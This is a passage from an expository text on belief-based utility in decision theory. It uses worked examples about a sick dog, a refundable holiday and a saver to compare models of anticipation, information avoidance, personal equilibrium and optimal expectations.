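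Dillenberger and Raymond's own model has room for another feeling. You may care about how your beliefs change as well as what they are. Suppose the kennel gives you a hint today, which will move your credence from 1/2 to either 3/4 or 1/4, and the truth on Friday. Your utility has three parts:

- the expected utility of the dog's health, ½u(well) + ½u(ill)
- what you feel today, ½v1(½, ¾) + ½v1(½, ¼)
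- what you feel on Friday, ⅜v2(¾, 1) + ⅛v2(¾, 0) + ⅛v2(¼, 1) + ⅜v2(¼, 0)

The numbers in each bracket are your credences before and after the news, in that order. Caplin and Leahy's theory is the special case in which only the second number matters. In a model by Kőszegi and Rabin, the change from the first to the second matters, and people dislike bad news more than they like equally good news. Suppose a rise in your credence adds its size to your utility and a fall subtracts twice its size. If we leave out the first part, which never varies, the kennel's possible plans compare as follows.

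| Plan | Feelings today | Feelings on Friday | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole truth today | −0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Hint today, truth on Friday | −0.125 | −0.1875 | −0.3125 |
| Nothing until Friday | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

If drops in your hopes count twice as much as rises, you don't mind when you hear the news, as long as you hear it all at once. A hint could raise your hopes, and later news could then lower them again. Dillenberger and Raymond prove that nobody who cares only about the level of their beliefs can have these preferences. So choices can distinguish caring about levels from caring about changes, even though they can't distinguish anxiety from a taste for late news.

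Dillenberger and Raymond state their conditions in terms of choices between sources of information, which an experimenter can observe. For example, suppose a patient prefers medical test A to test B. Under their model, she must also prefer a 30% chance of A, with test C otherwise, to a 30% chance of B, with test C otherwise. If she doesn't, no choice of v1 and v2 makes the model fit her preferences.

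However, everyone in the model eventually learns the truth, so nobody ends up with a sad dog they believe is happy, and the model doesn't cover the choice between buttons A and B. "Additive" here is a weaker condition than "separable" was earlier, because v2 can depend jointly on what you expected and what turned out to be true.

These models all assume that a belief has its full effect whether or not you are thinking about it. Russell Golman and George Loewenstein instead weight each belief by how much attention it gets. They use the term "information gap" for a question that you are aware of but can't answer. Hearing the answer changes your belief and draws your attention to it. Suppose that thinking about your dog has value 7p − 4 when your credence that it is well is p. You are busy, so the belief has a weight of only 0.1, but a test result would raise the weight to 1.

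| Credence that the dog is well | Utility if you stay busy | Expected utility if you hear the result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.19 | −1.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 1.6 |

You avoid the result when you expect bad news and want it when you expect good news. Curvature doesn't cause this pattern, because the value of the belief is a straight-line function of your credence here. A square-root function would make you avoid the result at either credence. The theory also covers curiosity, since an unanswered question that holds your attention can be unpleasant until you learn the answer. In experiments by Golman, Loewenstein and colleagues (2021), reported in *The Demand for, and Avoidance of, Information*, people sought answers more when the questions seemed important, when they had just become aware of them and when they expected good news.

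### What a refusal proves

Good's theorem implies that an ordinary agent won't pay to avoid free evidence. If Henrik gives up a wage to avoid learning about his talent, at least one of the theorem's assumptions doesn't hold for him. A preference about his own beliefs would explain this, but so would several other things.

He might expect to misuse the evidence. In the scratching dog example, you might know that you always read blood tests the wrong way round. You would then choose the diet after a positive result and antibiotics after a negative one, for an expected utility of 1.8 + 2.8 = 4.6. Deciding now has an expected utility of 6.4, so you should refuse the test even if you care only about the dog.

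The evidence might also have harmful effects that an observer overlooks. Henrik's employer might see his results and pay him less, or a bad medical report might itself make a patient worse. Such people may refuse to look because of what would happen in the world, and would refuse even if they placed no value on their own beliefs.

Less obviously, the agent's credences may not be exact numbers. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem doesn't extend to agents with imprecise beliefs, given plausible rules for how they should decide. Suppose a woman can pay 40p for a bet that wins £1 if a fair coin has landed heads. She has so little evidence about her dog's health that her credence that it is well ranges from 0.1 to 0.9. The coin has nothing to do with the dog. A friend who has seen the coin and the dog offers to tell her whether they "match", meaning that the coin landed heads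 and the dog is well, or the coin landed tails and the dog is ill.

If they match, the coin landed heads exactly if the dog is well, so her credence in heads will cover the range from 0.1 to 0.9. If they don't match, the coin landed heads exactly if the dog is ill, and the range is the same. Suppose she cares only about the money and judges every bet by the least favourable credence in her range. Before hearing from her friend, she expects to gain 50p − 40p = 10p from the bet. Afterwards, whichever answer she gets, her lowest expected gain is 10p − 40p = −30p, so she won't bet. If she foresees this and can't commit herself to the bet in advance, she will refuse the free information, and would even pay a few pence to avoid it.

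This explanation and the one about misreading tests both depend on her having a bet to make. Neither gives an agent a reason to avoid evidence it can't act on. Dillenberger and Raymond leave actions out of their model partly for this reason, so that any preference about information must concern the information itself. If someone pays not to hear a result that nothing can be done about and no one else will learn, a belief-directed preference becomes a much more likely explanation. The observer still has to rule out effects of the news on the person's health or later conduct, which may be difficult when the result is a diagnosis.

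## What choices can reveal about the two kinds of preference

People who pay to avoid news they can't use probably care about what they believe, but people who are indifferent to such news may care just as much, if each extra point of confidence is worth the same to them.

### Three owners who choose alike

Suppose the owner of a sick dog would give up £w for the dog to be happy, whatever the owner believes. The owner would also give up £b to be certain that the dog is happy instead of certain that it is sad, and proportionate amounts for smaller gains in confidence. Leaving aside the money spent, the owner's utility is:

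U = wX + bE1[X]

Later beliefs are calibrated if they match the present probabilities. For example, among the cases where the owner will be 70% confident, the owner now expects the dog to be happy in 70% of them. Owners who remember what they chose and learn only from honest evidence expect to be calibrated, so their two forecasts agree for every option, and:

E0[U] = wE0[X] + bE0[E1[X]] = (w + b)E0[X]

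The two weights now appear only as a sum. Suppose three owners all have w + b = £100, but Maya cares only about the dog, Lena only about her belief, and Omar equally about both. A cheap treatment gives the dog a 0.4 chance of happiness, and an expensive one gives it a 0.7 chance. Each owner will pay up to 0.3 × £100 = £30 extra for the expensive treatment. Their choices differ only when they reach the two buttons.

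| Owner | w | b | Extra payment for the better treatment | Value of button A | Value of button B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | £100 | £0 | £30 | £0 | £100 |
| Omar | £50 | £50 | £30 | £47.50 | £52.50 |
| Lena | £0 | £100 | £30 | £95 | £5 |

Maya and Omar press B, and Lena presses A. Knowing the sum doesn't rule out preferences much worse than Lena's. Someone with w = −£100 and b = £200 wants the dog to suffer but wants to believe it is happy. They will also pay £30 for the better treatment, because the only honest way to become confident that the dog is happy is to make its happiness likely.

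If preferences merely represent the choices people have made, the three owners have the same preferences until somebody builds the buttons. A defender of revealed preference can avoid this conclusion by counting what people would choose as well as what they have chosen. The difference between Maya and Lena then lies partly in what they would do if the buttons existed.

### Any utility function reduces to a function of credence

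The result doesn't depend on adding up two parts. Let p be the owner's later credence that the dog is happy, and let u(X, p) be any utility function over the dog's mood and that credence. If the owner is calibrated, the dog will be happy in a fraction p of the cases where the credence is p, so the average utility in those cases is:

φ(p) = p × u(1, p) + (1 − p) × u(0, p)

The dog's mood does not appear in φ. Each option gives the owner some chance of ending up with each credence, and the option's expected utility is the average of φ weighted by those chances. An observer who saw every possible choice among honest options could work out φ, up to the choice of zero and unit, but not u, because many different functions u produce the same φ. One of them is always u(X, p) = φ(p), which does not depend on the dog's mood. So for any calibrated agent, there is a purely belief-directed agent who would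 make the same choices among these options.

The reverse doesn't hold. For an agent that cares only about the dog and has nothing left to decide, φ is a straight line. A later decision, such as choosing a treatment after a blood test, can bend the line upwards, as in the scratching dog example. Economists call φ a reduced-form payoff because it already accounts for what the agent will do with the belief, and Whitmeyer (2022), in *Making Information More Valuable*, uses it to work out which changes to a decision problem make information more valuable. An observer who doesn't know about the later decision could easily mistake an interest in treating the dog for a taste for certainty.

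A truth-lover who loses the square of its error expects to lose p(1 − p), as we saw earlier. Someone who simply hates being undecided has utility −p(1 − p) whether or not the belief is true, so this person loses nothing when certain and 0.25 when evenly divided. No choice among honest options can distinguish these two people, and both are indifferent between the two buttons. Their choices differ when they can either press button A or let a fair coin decide the dog's mood, without ever hearing the result. The coin gives each of them −0.25. Button A gives the truth-lover −0.95² ≈ −0.90 and the hater of indecision −0.95 × 0.05 ≈ −0.05, so the truth-lover takes the coin and the other presses A.

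People can also want both the truth and a happy dog. Each of the following utility functions has φ(p) = p², so three people with one function each would agree about every treatment and every test.

| What the person wants | Utility | Button A | Button B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A happy dog and an accurate belief | X − (X − p)² | −0.90 | 0.10 |
| The comfort of a happy belief, but only if it is true | Xp | 0 | 0.05 |
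| The comfort of a happy belief, true or false | p² | 0.90 | 0.00 |

### Opposite tastes and the same evidence

The observer learns even less by watching only which evidence people seek. In *Can anticipatory feelings explain anomalous choices of information sources?*, Eliaz and Spiegler (2006) studied agents that update by Bayes' rule and choose among signals, such as medical tests or newspapers. They let utility depend jointly on the state of the world, the agent's later action and its later belief, and showed that this reduces to a function of the later belief alone. They also proved that subtracting any straight line from that function leaves every choice of signal unchanged.

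Suppose a woman has utility 2p − p², where p is her credence that her neighbor's dog is well. A man the dog once bit has utility −p², where p is his own credence that it is well. She is happiest when certain that the dog is well, and he when certain that it is ill. Both start with a credence of 0.5, and neither can do anything about the dog.

| What they hear | Her expected utility | His expected utility |
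|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| A report that is right 80% of the time | 0.66 | −0.34 |
| The whole truth | 0.50 | −0.50 |

The two agents' utilities differ by 2p, and honest evidence keeps the average of p at 0.5, so their average utilities differ by 1 in every row. Both prefer to hear nothing. An economist who saw only these choices could tell that both dislike news, but not which news each would dislike.

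Eliaz and Spiegler compare a signal to a fair bet, with the agent's credence in place of its wealth. If you watched a gambler choose only among fair bets, you could learn how much risk the gambler tolerates, but not whether the gambler would rather be rich or poor. Unlike signals, treatments change the average credence. The woman would pay for a treatment that helps the dog, and the man would pay to prevent it. These payments reveal the direction of their tastes, but not whether the tastes are about the dog or about the belief.

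Salonia (2025), in *Identifying Belief-dependent Preferences*, credits Liang (2017) with a similar result for choices that involve acts as well as information. As Salonia states it, an observer can't rule out a second utility function that differs from the first by an amount for each state, weighted by the agent's credence in that state.

Eliaz and Spiegler also argue that utility from beliefs fails to explain some of the behaviour that inspired it. Many patients seem to want tests when they are fairly sure they are healthy and to avoid them when they fear they are ill. We can see the difficulty by subtracting a straight line from φ so that it equals 0 at credences 0 and 1. This changes no choice of signal, and it makes hearing the whole truth worth 0 at any starting credence.

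Suppose a patient who is 99% sure of being healthy prefers the whole truth to any partial report. One partial report would make the patient certain of good health with probability 0.986, and otherwise leave the patient with a credence of 0.3. That report is worth 0.014 × φ(0.3), so φ(0.3) can't be positive. A patient who starts at 0.3 therefore does at least as well by hearing the truth as by staying ignorant. The same reasoning applies to every other credence, so the patient never has a reason to avoid the truth.

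The proof requires the confident patient to prefer the whole truth to every partial report. The model can fit a patient with a weaker preference, who prefers the whole truth to no report when confident and has the reverse preference when worried, if φ is positive at low credences and negative at high ones. Even when confident, this patient would have to prefer some partial reports to the whole truth, which is strange but possible. Golman and Loewenstein's attention theory can produce the original pattern because it allows hearing a result to change how much a belief matters, which φ cannot represent.

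Their other example is a student choosing a thesis adviser. A lenient adviser praises every good thesis and some bad ones, a tough adviser criticises every bad thesis and some good ones, and an honest adviser is always right. It seems natural for an insecure student to prefer the lenient adviser to the honest one, and the honest one to the tough one. But praise from a lenient adviser is weaker evidence that the thesis is good. If the student starts 60% confident and the lenient adviser praises a quarter of bad theses, the student has a 70% chance of hearing praise, but praise raises their confidence only to 86%. With the honest adviser, the chance of praise is 60%, and praise raises their confidence to 100%. Eliaz and Spiegler prove that, when the advisers' biases are slight, no function φ gives the student's ranking at every starting confidence above 50%.

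They conclude that economists should drop expected utility, let utility depend on the earlier belief as well as the later one, or drop Bayesian updating, and they favour the last option. A dislike of unknown probabilities could also explain why people avoid news. Li (2020), in *Preferences for partial information and ambiguity*, shows that this dislike can make people turn down partial information even if they are consistent over time.

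### Choices that separate the dog from the belief

An observer can separate w from b by finding an option that breaks the link between the two forecasts. The option doesn't have to involve a false belief. Suppose the three owners choose a treatment, then forget which one they chose and what they paid, and never hear how the dog is. Their later estimate will be the same whichever treatment they choose, so the better treatment is now worth only 0.3w. Maya will still pay £30 for it, Omar will pay £15 and Lena will pay nothing. Even if the owners later guess their choice from what they know of their own characters, they will make the same guess whichever treatment they chose.

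Another advantage of forgetting is that the owner loses the memory with either treatment, so an objection to losing it doesn't affect the choice between them. Similarly, an objection to being tampered with doesn't affect the choice between the two buttons if both tamper with the owner in the same way, but it can affect a choice between a button and an honest test.

This method also works when utility isn't a sum. If the later credence will be p whatever the owner does, changing the dog's mood from sad to happy is worth:

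D(p) = u(1, p) − u(0, p)

An observer could measure D at different credences by using forged reports of different strengths. The observer could find φ from honest choices, and the definition of φ then gives u(0, p) = φ(p) − p × D(p). Adding D(p) gives u(1, p). For the truth-lover, D(p) = 2p − 1, which is negative when p is below one half, because someone who will think the dog is sad can be right only if the dog is sad. For the person who hates indecision, D is 0 at every credence. In principle, choices can reveal all of u, but only if the observer can offer both honest and dishonest options and knows what the owners expect from each.

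Those expectations are themselves difficult to measure. Economists usually measure credences by offering bets, but this can mislead when people care about the event they are betting on. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, gives the example of a woman whose husband is paralysed and who thinks he has a 10% chance of recovering within a year. Extra money would be worth more to her if he recovered, because they could spend it together. If it were worth twice as much, she would bet as though his chance were 0.2 / 1.1, or about 18%.

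Tsakas proposes betting on something else that she doesn't care about once her husband's health is settled. Suppose he is in a drug trial, with an even chance of getting the drug or a placebo. She bets on whether he got the placebo, first supposing that he recovers and then supposing that he doesn't. If her bets imply probabilities of 25% and 56.25%, her probability r that he will recover in the trial must satisfy:

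0.25r + 0.5625(1 − r) = 0.5

So r = 0.2. Her probability that he gets the placebo and recovers is 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. Dividing this by the 0.5 chance of a placebo gives 0.1, her credence that he will recover without the drug, which is what the observer wanted to know. The method assumes that she doesn't mind which pill he took, but an observer can choose a trial where that is plausible.

### A friend who already knows

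Another way to break the link is to look at the choices of someone who already knows the truth. In *Belief-Based Utility*, Rabin returns to Henrik, the widget maker, and assumes that the value of Henrik's self-image is proportional to his credence that he is talented. Henrik then seeks information only to make better decisions, whether he enjoys thinking himself talented, hates it or doesn't care. But his well-informed friend Bjorn would behave differently in each case. *Belief-Based Utility* calls this "altruistic revealed preference".

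Suppose the three dog owners are each 60% confident that their dogs are happy. A friend has seen that the dogs are happy, but the owners don't know the friend has seen them. A call from the friend would raise an owner's credence from 0.6 to 1, which is worth 0.4b. A friend who wanted only what the owner wants would therefore pay up to £40 to call Lena, £20 to call Omar and nothing to call Maya. The call can't change whether the dog is happy, so its value doesn't depend on w. Combining b with the £100 total from the treatment choices then gives w.

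The owners can't reveal b by asking the friend to pass on only good news, because silence would then be bad news, as it was for Henrik, and their average credence would still be 0.6. The friend can count on raising their confidence only because the friend already knows the news. Eliaz and Spiegler describe a 2004 model by Caplin and Leahy in which a physician is in the same position. The physician knows whether a patient is well and decides whether to tell the patient, caring only about the patient's utility, which depends on what the patient believes.

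This evidence is indirect because the friend's calls show what the friend thinks is good for the owner, and the friend could be wrong. A friend might also call Maya because they believe people have a right to know.

### Outcomes that nobody will report

Caring about something you will never learn about does not by itself show that you value the thing itself, because your choice can still affect what you later believe. For example, people who remember paying to have their names etched on the plaque on Wentworth's spacecraft can believe for the rest of their lives that their names are in space. Similarly, if nobody will ever tell the three dog owners how their dogs are, their later credences will be 0.4 after the cheap treatment and 0.7 after the expensive one, and each of them will still pay £30. Lena stops paying only when she will forget her choice.

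Choices involving outcomes that people never learn can reveal more about their preferences. *The value of useless information* (Alaoui, 2012) models people who choose between lotteries whose results they will see and lotteries whose results they never will. The model uses one function, u, for seen results and another, v, to find the certain outcome that would be as good as an unseen lottery.

Suppose a dog you have given away will live for either 4 or 16 more years, with equal chances, and u is the square root of the number of years. If you will find out which, the lottery is worth ½ × 2 + ½ × 4 = 3. If you will never find out and v is the number of years, the lottery is as good as a certain 10 years, which is worth √10 ≈ 3.16, so you would rather not find out. Alaoui calls people with this preference "doubt-prone". If v were also the square root, never finding out would be as good as a certain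 9 years, which is worth 3, and you wouldn't mind either way.

The model's motivating example is Huntington's disease, an inherited condition with no known cure that usually appears in middle age. People who test for their own risk would eventually have found out anyway, so their choice shows when they want to know. A prenatal test can tell parents something they might otherwise never learn, because they may die before their child is old enough to have symptoms. Many people who have taken the first test refuse the second. This suggests that they want never to know, rather than to know later, though some parents may also fear that other people would treat the child differently.

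Alaoui assumes that seeing an outcome makes no difference if you were already certain of it. In an earlier version of *The value of useless information*, Alaoui (2008) uses this assumption to explain why labelling outcomes as "observed" or "unobserved" isn't enough to represent a taste for doubt. You can't knowingly receive an unobserved outcome for certain, because you would then know what it was. The assumption also explains why the model can't separate w from b. When an outcome is certain, the fact and the belief agree, so u measures the value of both together. Comparing u with v shows only how the person feels about doubt.

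### Evidence that people distort

The original problem arises because Bayesian updating keeps the average later credence equal to the present one, so people who update badly may reveal more about their preferences. Suppose the owners, still 60% confident that their dogs are happy, can hear from the neighbour who is right 80% of the time. They would correctly raise their credence to 0.857 after good news, but they know they would ignore bad news and stay at 0.6. They expect good news with probability 0.56, so their expected later credence is 0.56 × 0.857 + 0.44 × 0.6 = 0.744, which is 0.144 above their present credence. Their bias therefore has the same effect as a mild version of button A. If there is nothing to decide afterwards, Lena will pay up to 0.144 × £100 = £14.40 for the report, Omar up to £7.20 and Maya nothing.

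This calculation assumes that an observer already knows how the owners distort the news. Salonia tries to work out both the distortion and the preference from choices among contingent menus. A contingent menu determines which options a person is likely to have later, depending on the state of the world, so seeing the options gives the person news about that state. In one of Salonia's examples, an investor decides whether to open a banking app. If she opens it, she sees her balance, which determines what she can invest and gives her information about the market. If she doesn't open it, she learns nothing and cannot invest.

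In the model, the investor would like to act on the belief that the evidence supports, but she is tempted to act on the belief she would have if the evidence had been what she most wanted to see. She compromises between the two, and resisting the temptation lowers her utility. She foresees this, so she may want to read the evidence but let an adviser follow a plan she made in advance. An ordinary agent wouldn't pay to have fewer options, so a demand for this kind of commitment reveals the temptation.

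Salonia's most distinctive axiom rules out temptation when the same option is best under both the true evidence and the preferred evidence. Under this axiom, the distortion comes from what the investor likes to believe rather than from careless reasoning. Salonia concludes that choices among contingent menus identify the investor's original credences, her distorted beliefs, the strength of the temptation and her tastes over both outcomes and beliefs.

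The last part of that conclusion looks too strong. Suppose two investors think that good and bad markets are equally likely. They value money the same way and feel the temptation equally strongly, but being sure of a good market is worth 1 unit of utility to one of them and 2 units to the other. Both would distort mixed evidence into proof of a good market. In Salonia's formula, the distorted belief enters only through the disutility of resisting temptation. That disutility is a difference between two options under the same distorted belief, so the pleasure of holding the belief cancels out. The pleasure of the correctly updated belief remains, but it averages 0.5 for one investor and 1 for the other whatever they choose, so they rank all contingent menus the same way. Because they distort evidence toward the belief they would like to hold, their choices reveal which belief that is, but apparently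 not how much it is worth to them.

### What the axioms require

Neither Liang's model nor the one in *Preference for Knowledge* (Rommeswinkel, Chang and Hsu, 2023) relies on distortion. Liang studies acts whose prizes are lotteries and lets people care about what their choices will allow them to infer. *Preference for Knowledge* uses a version of Savage's theory in which the outcome a person receives provides information about what has happened. It finds that several of Savage's axioms conflict with valuing that knowledge, including the sure-thing principle, which says that a choice between two acts shouldn't depend on what happens in cases where both give the same outcome.

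Suppose a dog has died of one of three equally likely illnesses, and the insurance payment is the only clue you will ever get to which one. Policy F pays £10 for either of the first two illnesses. Policy G pays £8 for the first and £11 for the second. Both policies pay the same amount for the third, so G pays 33p less on average. You value being able to name the illness correctly at 75p.

| Payment for the third illness | Chance of naming it under F | Chance of naming it under G | Value of G's extra information | Your choice |
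|---|---|---|---|---|
| £20 under both | 2/3 | 1 | 25p | F |
| £10 under both | 1/3 | 1 | 50p | G |

Changing a payment that the policies share reverses your choice, because you no longer learn anything from policy F when all its payments are £10. Rommeswinkel and colleagues represent such preferences as expected utility plus a value for how the outcomes divide up the possibilities. This value can show how much you want to know which illness it was, but not that you would rather believe in one illness than another, if each extra point of credence is worth the same to you. That preference adds the same amount however the possibilities are divided.

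Salonia's comparison of the three approaches shows how much depends on the choices an observer can see.

| Model | Choices the observer needs | What they identify | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang | Acts with lotteries as prizes, from which people draw inferences | Credences | Tastes for beliefs are independent of tastes for outcomes, and the model doesn't cover updating |
| Rommeswinkel and colleagues | Acts whose outcomes reveal what has happened | Credences and the value of knowledge | The value of knowledge is added to expected utility, and the model doesn't explain how people update |
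| Salonia | Contingent menus, including ones that limit later options | Credences, the direction of distortion and the strength of temptation | People distort evidence towards what they like to believe, and foresee that they will |

Salonia lets tastes for outcomes depend on the information a person receives, which the other two rule out when they identify credences. For example, a woman might enjoy a holiday less after bad news about her dog. This generality requires the observer to see people choose their future options before the news arrives, and to be able to offer them a way to limit their later choices.

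## When the valued belief concerns the agent's own choices

A dog owner's beliefs about her sick dog don't affect its health, so she can work out the dog's chances first and consider separately how it would feel to believe in them. People can't separate these steps when they care about beliefs about their own later choices. Someone who looks forward to a holiday believes that she will go on it. How much she gains by going may depend on what she expected to do, but she can predict her choice correctly only if she knows whether going will be her best option. Decision theorists usually solve a problem with several stages by starting from the last choice and working backwards, but here they can't evaluate the last choice until they know what she expected to choose.

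### Plans that survive being expected

Kőszegi (2010), in *Utility from anticipation and personal equilibrium*, escapes the circle by looking for expectations that lead people to fulfil them. In his model, a person forms an expectation in the first period and acts in the second, when it is too late to change what she expected. Let u(e, a) be her utility if she expected e and does a. A personal equilibrium is a plan that is best for someone who expects to follow it. In the simplest case, plan a is a personal equilibrium if, for every available alternative b:

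u(a, a) ≥ u(a, b)

Kőszegi's running example is a basketball player recovering from knee surgery who has to decide how hard to train. Suppose that looking forward to a full recovery gives her energy, while pessimism about it makes every session harder.

| | She trains | She skips training |
|---|---|---|
| She expected to train | 3 | 2 |
| She expected to skip training | 0 | 1 |

If she expected to train, she trains, because training gives her a utility of 3 and skipping gives her 2. If she expected to skip training, she skips it, because skipping gives her 1 and training gives her 0. Both plans are personal equilibria, although the first gives her more utility. An observer who knew her whole utility function still couldn't predict what she would do without also knowing what she expected.

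A shopper can face the same problem if falling short of an expectation hurts more than exceeding it pleases. Suppose a pair of shoes is worth £10 to you and costs £12. In addition to the value of the shoes and the money themselves, you count any gain relative to your expectations once and any loss twice. If you expected to buy the shoes, buying them gives you 10 − 12 = −2. Not buying gives you −20 for the missing shoes and +12 for the money saved, for a total of −8, so you buy them. If you expected not to buy them, not buying gives you 0. Buying gives you −2, plus 10 for the unexpected shoes, minus 24 for the unexpected expense, for a total of −16, so you don't buy them. Both plans are personal equilibria at any price between about £6.67 and £15.

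In *Reference-Dependent Consumption Plans*, Kőszegi and Rabin (2008) assume that people choose the preferred personal equilibrium, which is their favourite among the plans they could credibly carry out. The basketball player would then plan to train, and you would plan to leave the £12 shoes in the shop. This is plausible for someone who makes a plan before forming any expectations. But Kőszegi doubts that people with a pessimistic view of life can always adopt a better one. Switching plans can itself also be painful, since a shopper who already expects to own the shoes has to give them up in her imagination.

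### A holiday that is better without a refund

Sometimes the best plan isn't credible. In another of Kőszegi's examples, a restaurant-goer would most like to expect a light meal and then surprise herself with a rich one.

| | She eats a light meal | She eats a rich meal |
|---|---|---|
| She expected a light meal | 2 | 3 |
| She expected a rich meal | 0 | 1 |

She prefers the rich meal whatever she expected, so the only plan she can correctly expect to follow is to eat it, which gives her a utility of 1. Expecting a light meal and eating it would give her 2. Her utility function is the same before dinner and at the table. She departs from her favourite plan because, by the time she orders, her expectation is in the past and her order can no longer affect it.

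*Belief-Based Utility* illustrates this problem with a holiday that costs $10,000 and that the buyer has to book months ahead. Suppose looking forward to it is worth $7,000 to her and the trip itself, including the memories, is worth $5,000. Together they are worth $2,000 more than the price. The company will refund all but $50 if she cancels at least a day before she leaves.

By the last day for cancelling, she has had all the pleasure of looking forward to the trip. She can now have either a trip worth $5,000 or a refund of $9,950, so she will cancel. If she foresees this when deciding whether to book, she can't look forward to a trip she knows she won't take. Booking would cost her $50 and bring her no pleasure, so she doesn't book.

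Now suppose the company offers no refunds. On the last day, she can have either a trip worth $5,000 or nothing, so she will go. Because she knows this in advance, she can look forward to the trip, and booking leaves her $2,000 better off. With these figures, any refund below $5,000 would also work. The contract works only if she values the trip itself. If she valued only the anticipation, she would have no reason to go even after paying, so she would have no firm reason to expect that she would go.

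She stays at home when she can cancel a booking, but goes on holiday when the company removes that option. Standard theory doesn't allow this, because removing an option she wasn't going to take shouldn't change her choice. *Belief-Based Utility* treats her preferences as coherent and faults the axiom for not fitting them. She could have done better with the refundable holiday if she had wrongly believed that she would go, because she would have had $7,000 worth of anticipation for $50. Correct beliefs lead an ordinary agent to the best available results, but they prevented this buyer from enjoying the anticipation.

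### A saver who changes his mind

Yuki, another character in *Belief-Based Utility*, lives for three periods and divides his money y, which earns no interest, between them. Spending c in a period gives him utility ln(c) in that period. He also enjoys looking forward to his later spending, and each period of anticipation is worth as much to him as the spending itself. He wants to maximize his total utility over his whole life.

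Spending in the second period counts twice, once when Yuki looks forward to it in the first period and once when it happens. Spending in the third period counts three times. If he can commit himself at the start, he therefore maximises:

ln(c1) + 2 ln(c2) + 3 ln(c3)

An extra pound adds 1/c1 to this total in the first period, 2/c2 in the second and 3/c3 in the third. Under the best plan these amounts are equal, since otherwise he could gain by moving a pound from one period to another. So c2 is twice c1 and c3 is three times c1, and the shares are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6, or 3/18, 6/18 and 9/18.

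Suppose instead that he chooses again in the second period. The pleasure he took in the first period from looking forward is now over, so second-period spending counts once and third-period spending twice:

ln(c2) + 2 ln(c3)

He will therefore spend a third of whatever is left in the second period and two thirds in the third. In the first period, he foresees this and chooses c1 to maximise:

ln(c1) + 2 ln((y − c1)/3) + 3 ln(2(y − c1)/3) = ln(c1) + 5 ln(y − c1) + a constant

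Setting 1/c1 equal to 5/(y − c1) gives c1 = y/6, as before. He divides the remaining 15/18 into 5/18 and 10/18.

| | First period | Second period | Third period |
|---|---|---|---|
| With commitment | 3/18 | 6/18 | 9/18 |
| Without commitment | 3/18 | 5/18 | 10/18 |

Yuki has £18,000 to spend. When the second period arrives, he moves £1,000 of its planned spending to the third. This lowers his lifetime total by 2 ln(6/5) + 3 ln(9/10) ≈ 0.049, so at the start he would pay about £145 to be held to his original plan. He saves too much, which is the opposite of ordinary impatience.

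The inconsistency arises because Yuki enjoys his beliefs about later spending. *Belief-Based Utility* first writes his first-period utility as depending on his actual later spending, then rejects that formula as incoherent because only his beliefs about later spending can affect how he feels today. If the first formula were right, Yuki's choice in the second period would still affect his first-period utility, so he would keep the weights of 2 and 3 and carry out his original plan. When he commits to a plan in advance, both formulas give the same spending, so an observer could tell them apart only by letting him choose again.

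Anticipation can make people save too little as well as too much. In Kőszegi and Rabin's model, people care about changes in their expectations, and a surprise in today's spending can matter more to them than equal news about later spending. Suppose someone plans to spend the same amount this year and next year, and feels losses twice as strongly as gains. Moving a pound from next year to this year brings a pleasant surprise now and bad news about next year. If news about next year has less than half the weight of a surprise today, she gains by moving the pound, so her even plan isn't credible. If she is uncertain about her wealth, she may overspend at every level she thinks possible, even though she would have kept to her plan if she had known her wealth in advance.

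### Choosing what to believe

All these people have to forecast themselves accurately. In *Optimal Expectations*, Brunnermeier and Parker (2005) instead ask which beliefs would make a person happiest on average, given that the person will act on them. At each moment, happiness includes the expected utility of the future, calculated using the person's own beliefs. Optimal expectations are the subjective probabilities that maximise this happiness averaged over a lifetime, with possible outcomes weighted by their true probabilities. Optimism makes the future pleasant to think about, but it also leads to worse decisions.

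Suppose you have £100 and can bet any part of it at even odds on an event whose true probability is 0.6. Your utility is ln(W/£100), where W is your final wealth. You look forward to the result in the first period and spend the money in the second. If you believe the probability is q, where q is at least one half, you bet a fraction 2q − 1 of your money.

| Your belief | Your bet | Utility you expect | True expected utility | Average of the two |
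|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | £20 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 62% | £24 | 0.029 | 0.019 | 0.024 |
| 82% | £64 | 0.222 | −0.112 | 0.055 |
| 95% | £90 | 0.495 | −0.536 | −0.021 |

Raising your belief from 60% to 62% adds about 0.009 to the utility you expect and lowers your true expected utility by less than 0.001. The reduction is small at first because £20 is the best bet, and a slightly larger bet is almost as good. The reduction grows as the bet moves further from £20, and the best belief is about 82%. Brunnermeier and Parker find that investors of this kind may even buy an asset that loses money on average, if it offers a small chance of a very large gain. In one version of their model, people who are initially identical adopt different beliefs and gamble against one another.

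Brunnermeier and Parker treat the choice of beliefs as unconscious. Their agents adopt a set of probabilities once and then update by Bayes' rule, so their present estimate equals the estimate they expect to have later. They therefore satisfy Reflection, although their probabilities are wrong from the start. The bettor who believes the chance is 82% doesn't think of this belief as a comfort, and would say that he bets £64 because the odds are good.

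The model restricts which beliefs people can distort. They can misjudge how likely an event is, but they can't believe in an impossible event, and they know what each action would bring them in each event. You can be too hopeful about your lottery ticket, but you can't expect to win without one. Similarly, the woman with the refundable holiday couldn't simply believe that she would go. She would have to overestimate the chance of something that could make the trip worth more than the refund, such as perfect weather.

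*Belief-Based Utility* objects that these restrictions produce the result. If Yuki exaggerates his income, he enjoys thinking about his future but saves too little. He could instead believe in a wonderful afterlife for anyone who plans their spending correctly. This belief would be more pleasant than any fantasy about income and would give him a reason to make the right choices. If people could believe anything, they would not have to choose between pleasant beliefs and good decisions.

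The objection shows that the calculation applies only where people can distort the probability in question and can't turn to a harmless fantasy instead, but it doesn't refute the calculation for the bettor, who can change only that one probability. Brunnermeier and Parker suggest other restrictions, such as letting people deceive themselves only about their own ability. Each restriction could predict different mistakes, so the theory needs evidence about which beliefs people distort.

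Evidence that people shift their beliefs towards what they want is mixed. *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (Qiao, 2026) reports an experiment in which a computer picked one of two urns, X or Y, and showed participants a ball from it. The urn came from one of two carts with different mixtures of coloured balls, and participants didn't know which cart. They reported how likely they thought it was that the urn was X. In one part of the experiment, they earned the same whichever urn it was, and in the other they earned more if it was X.

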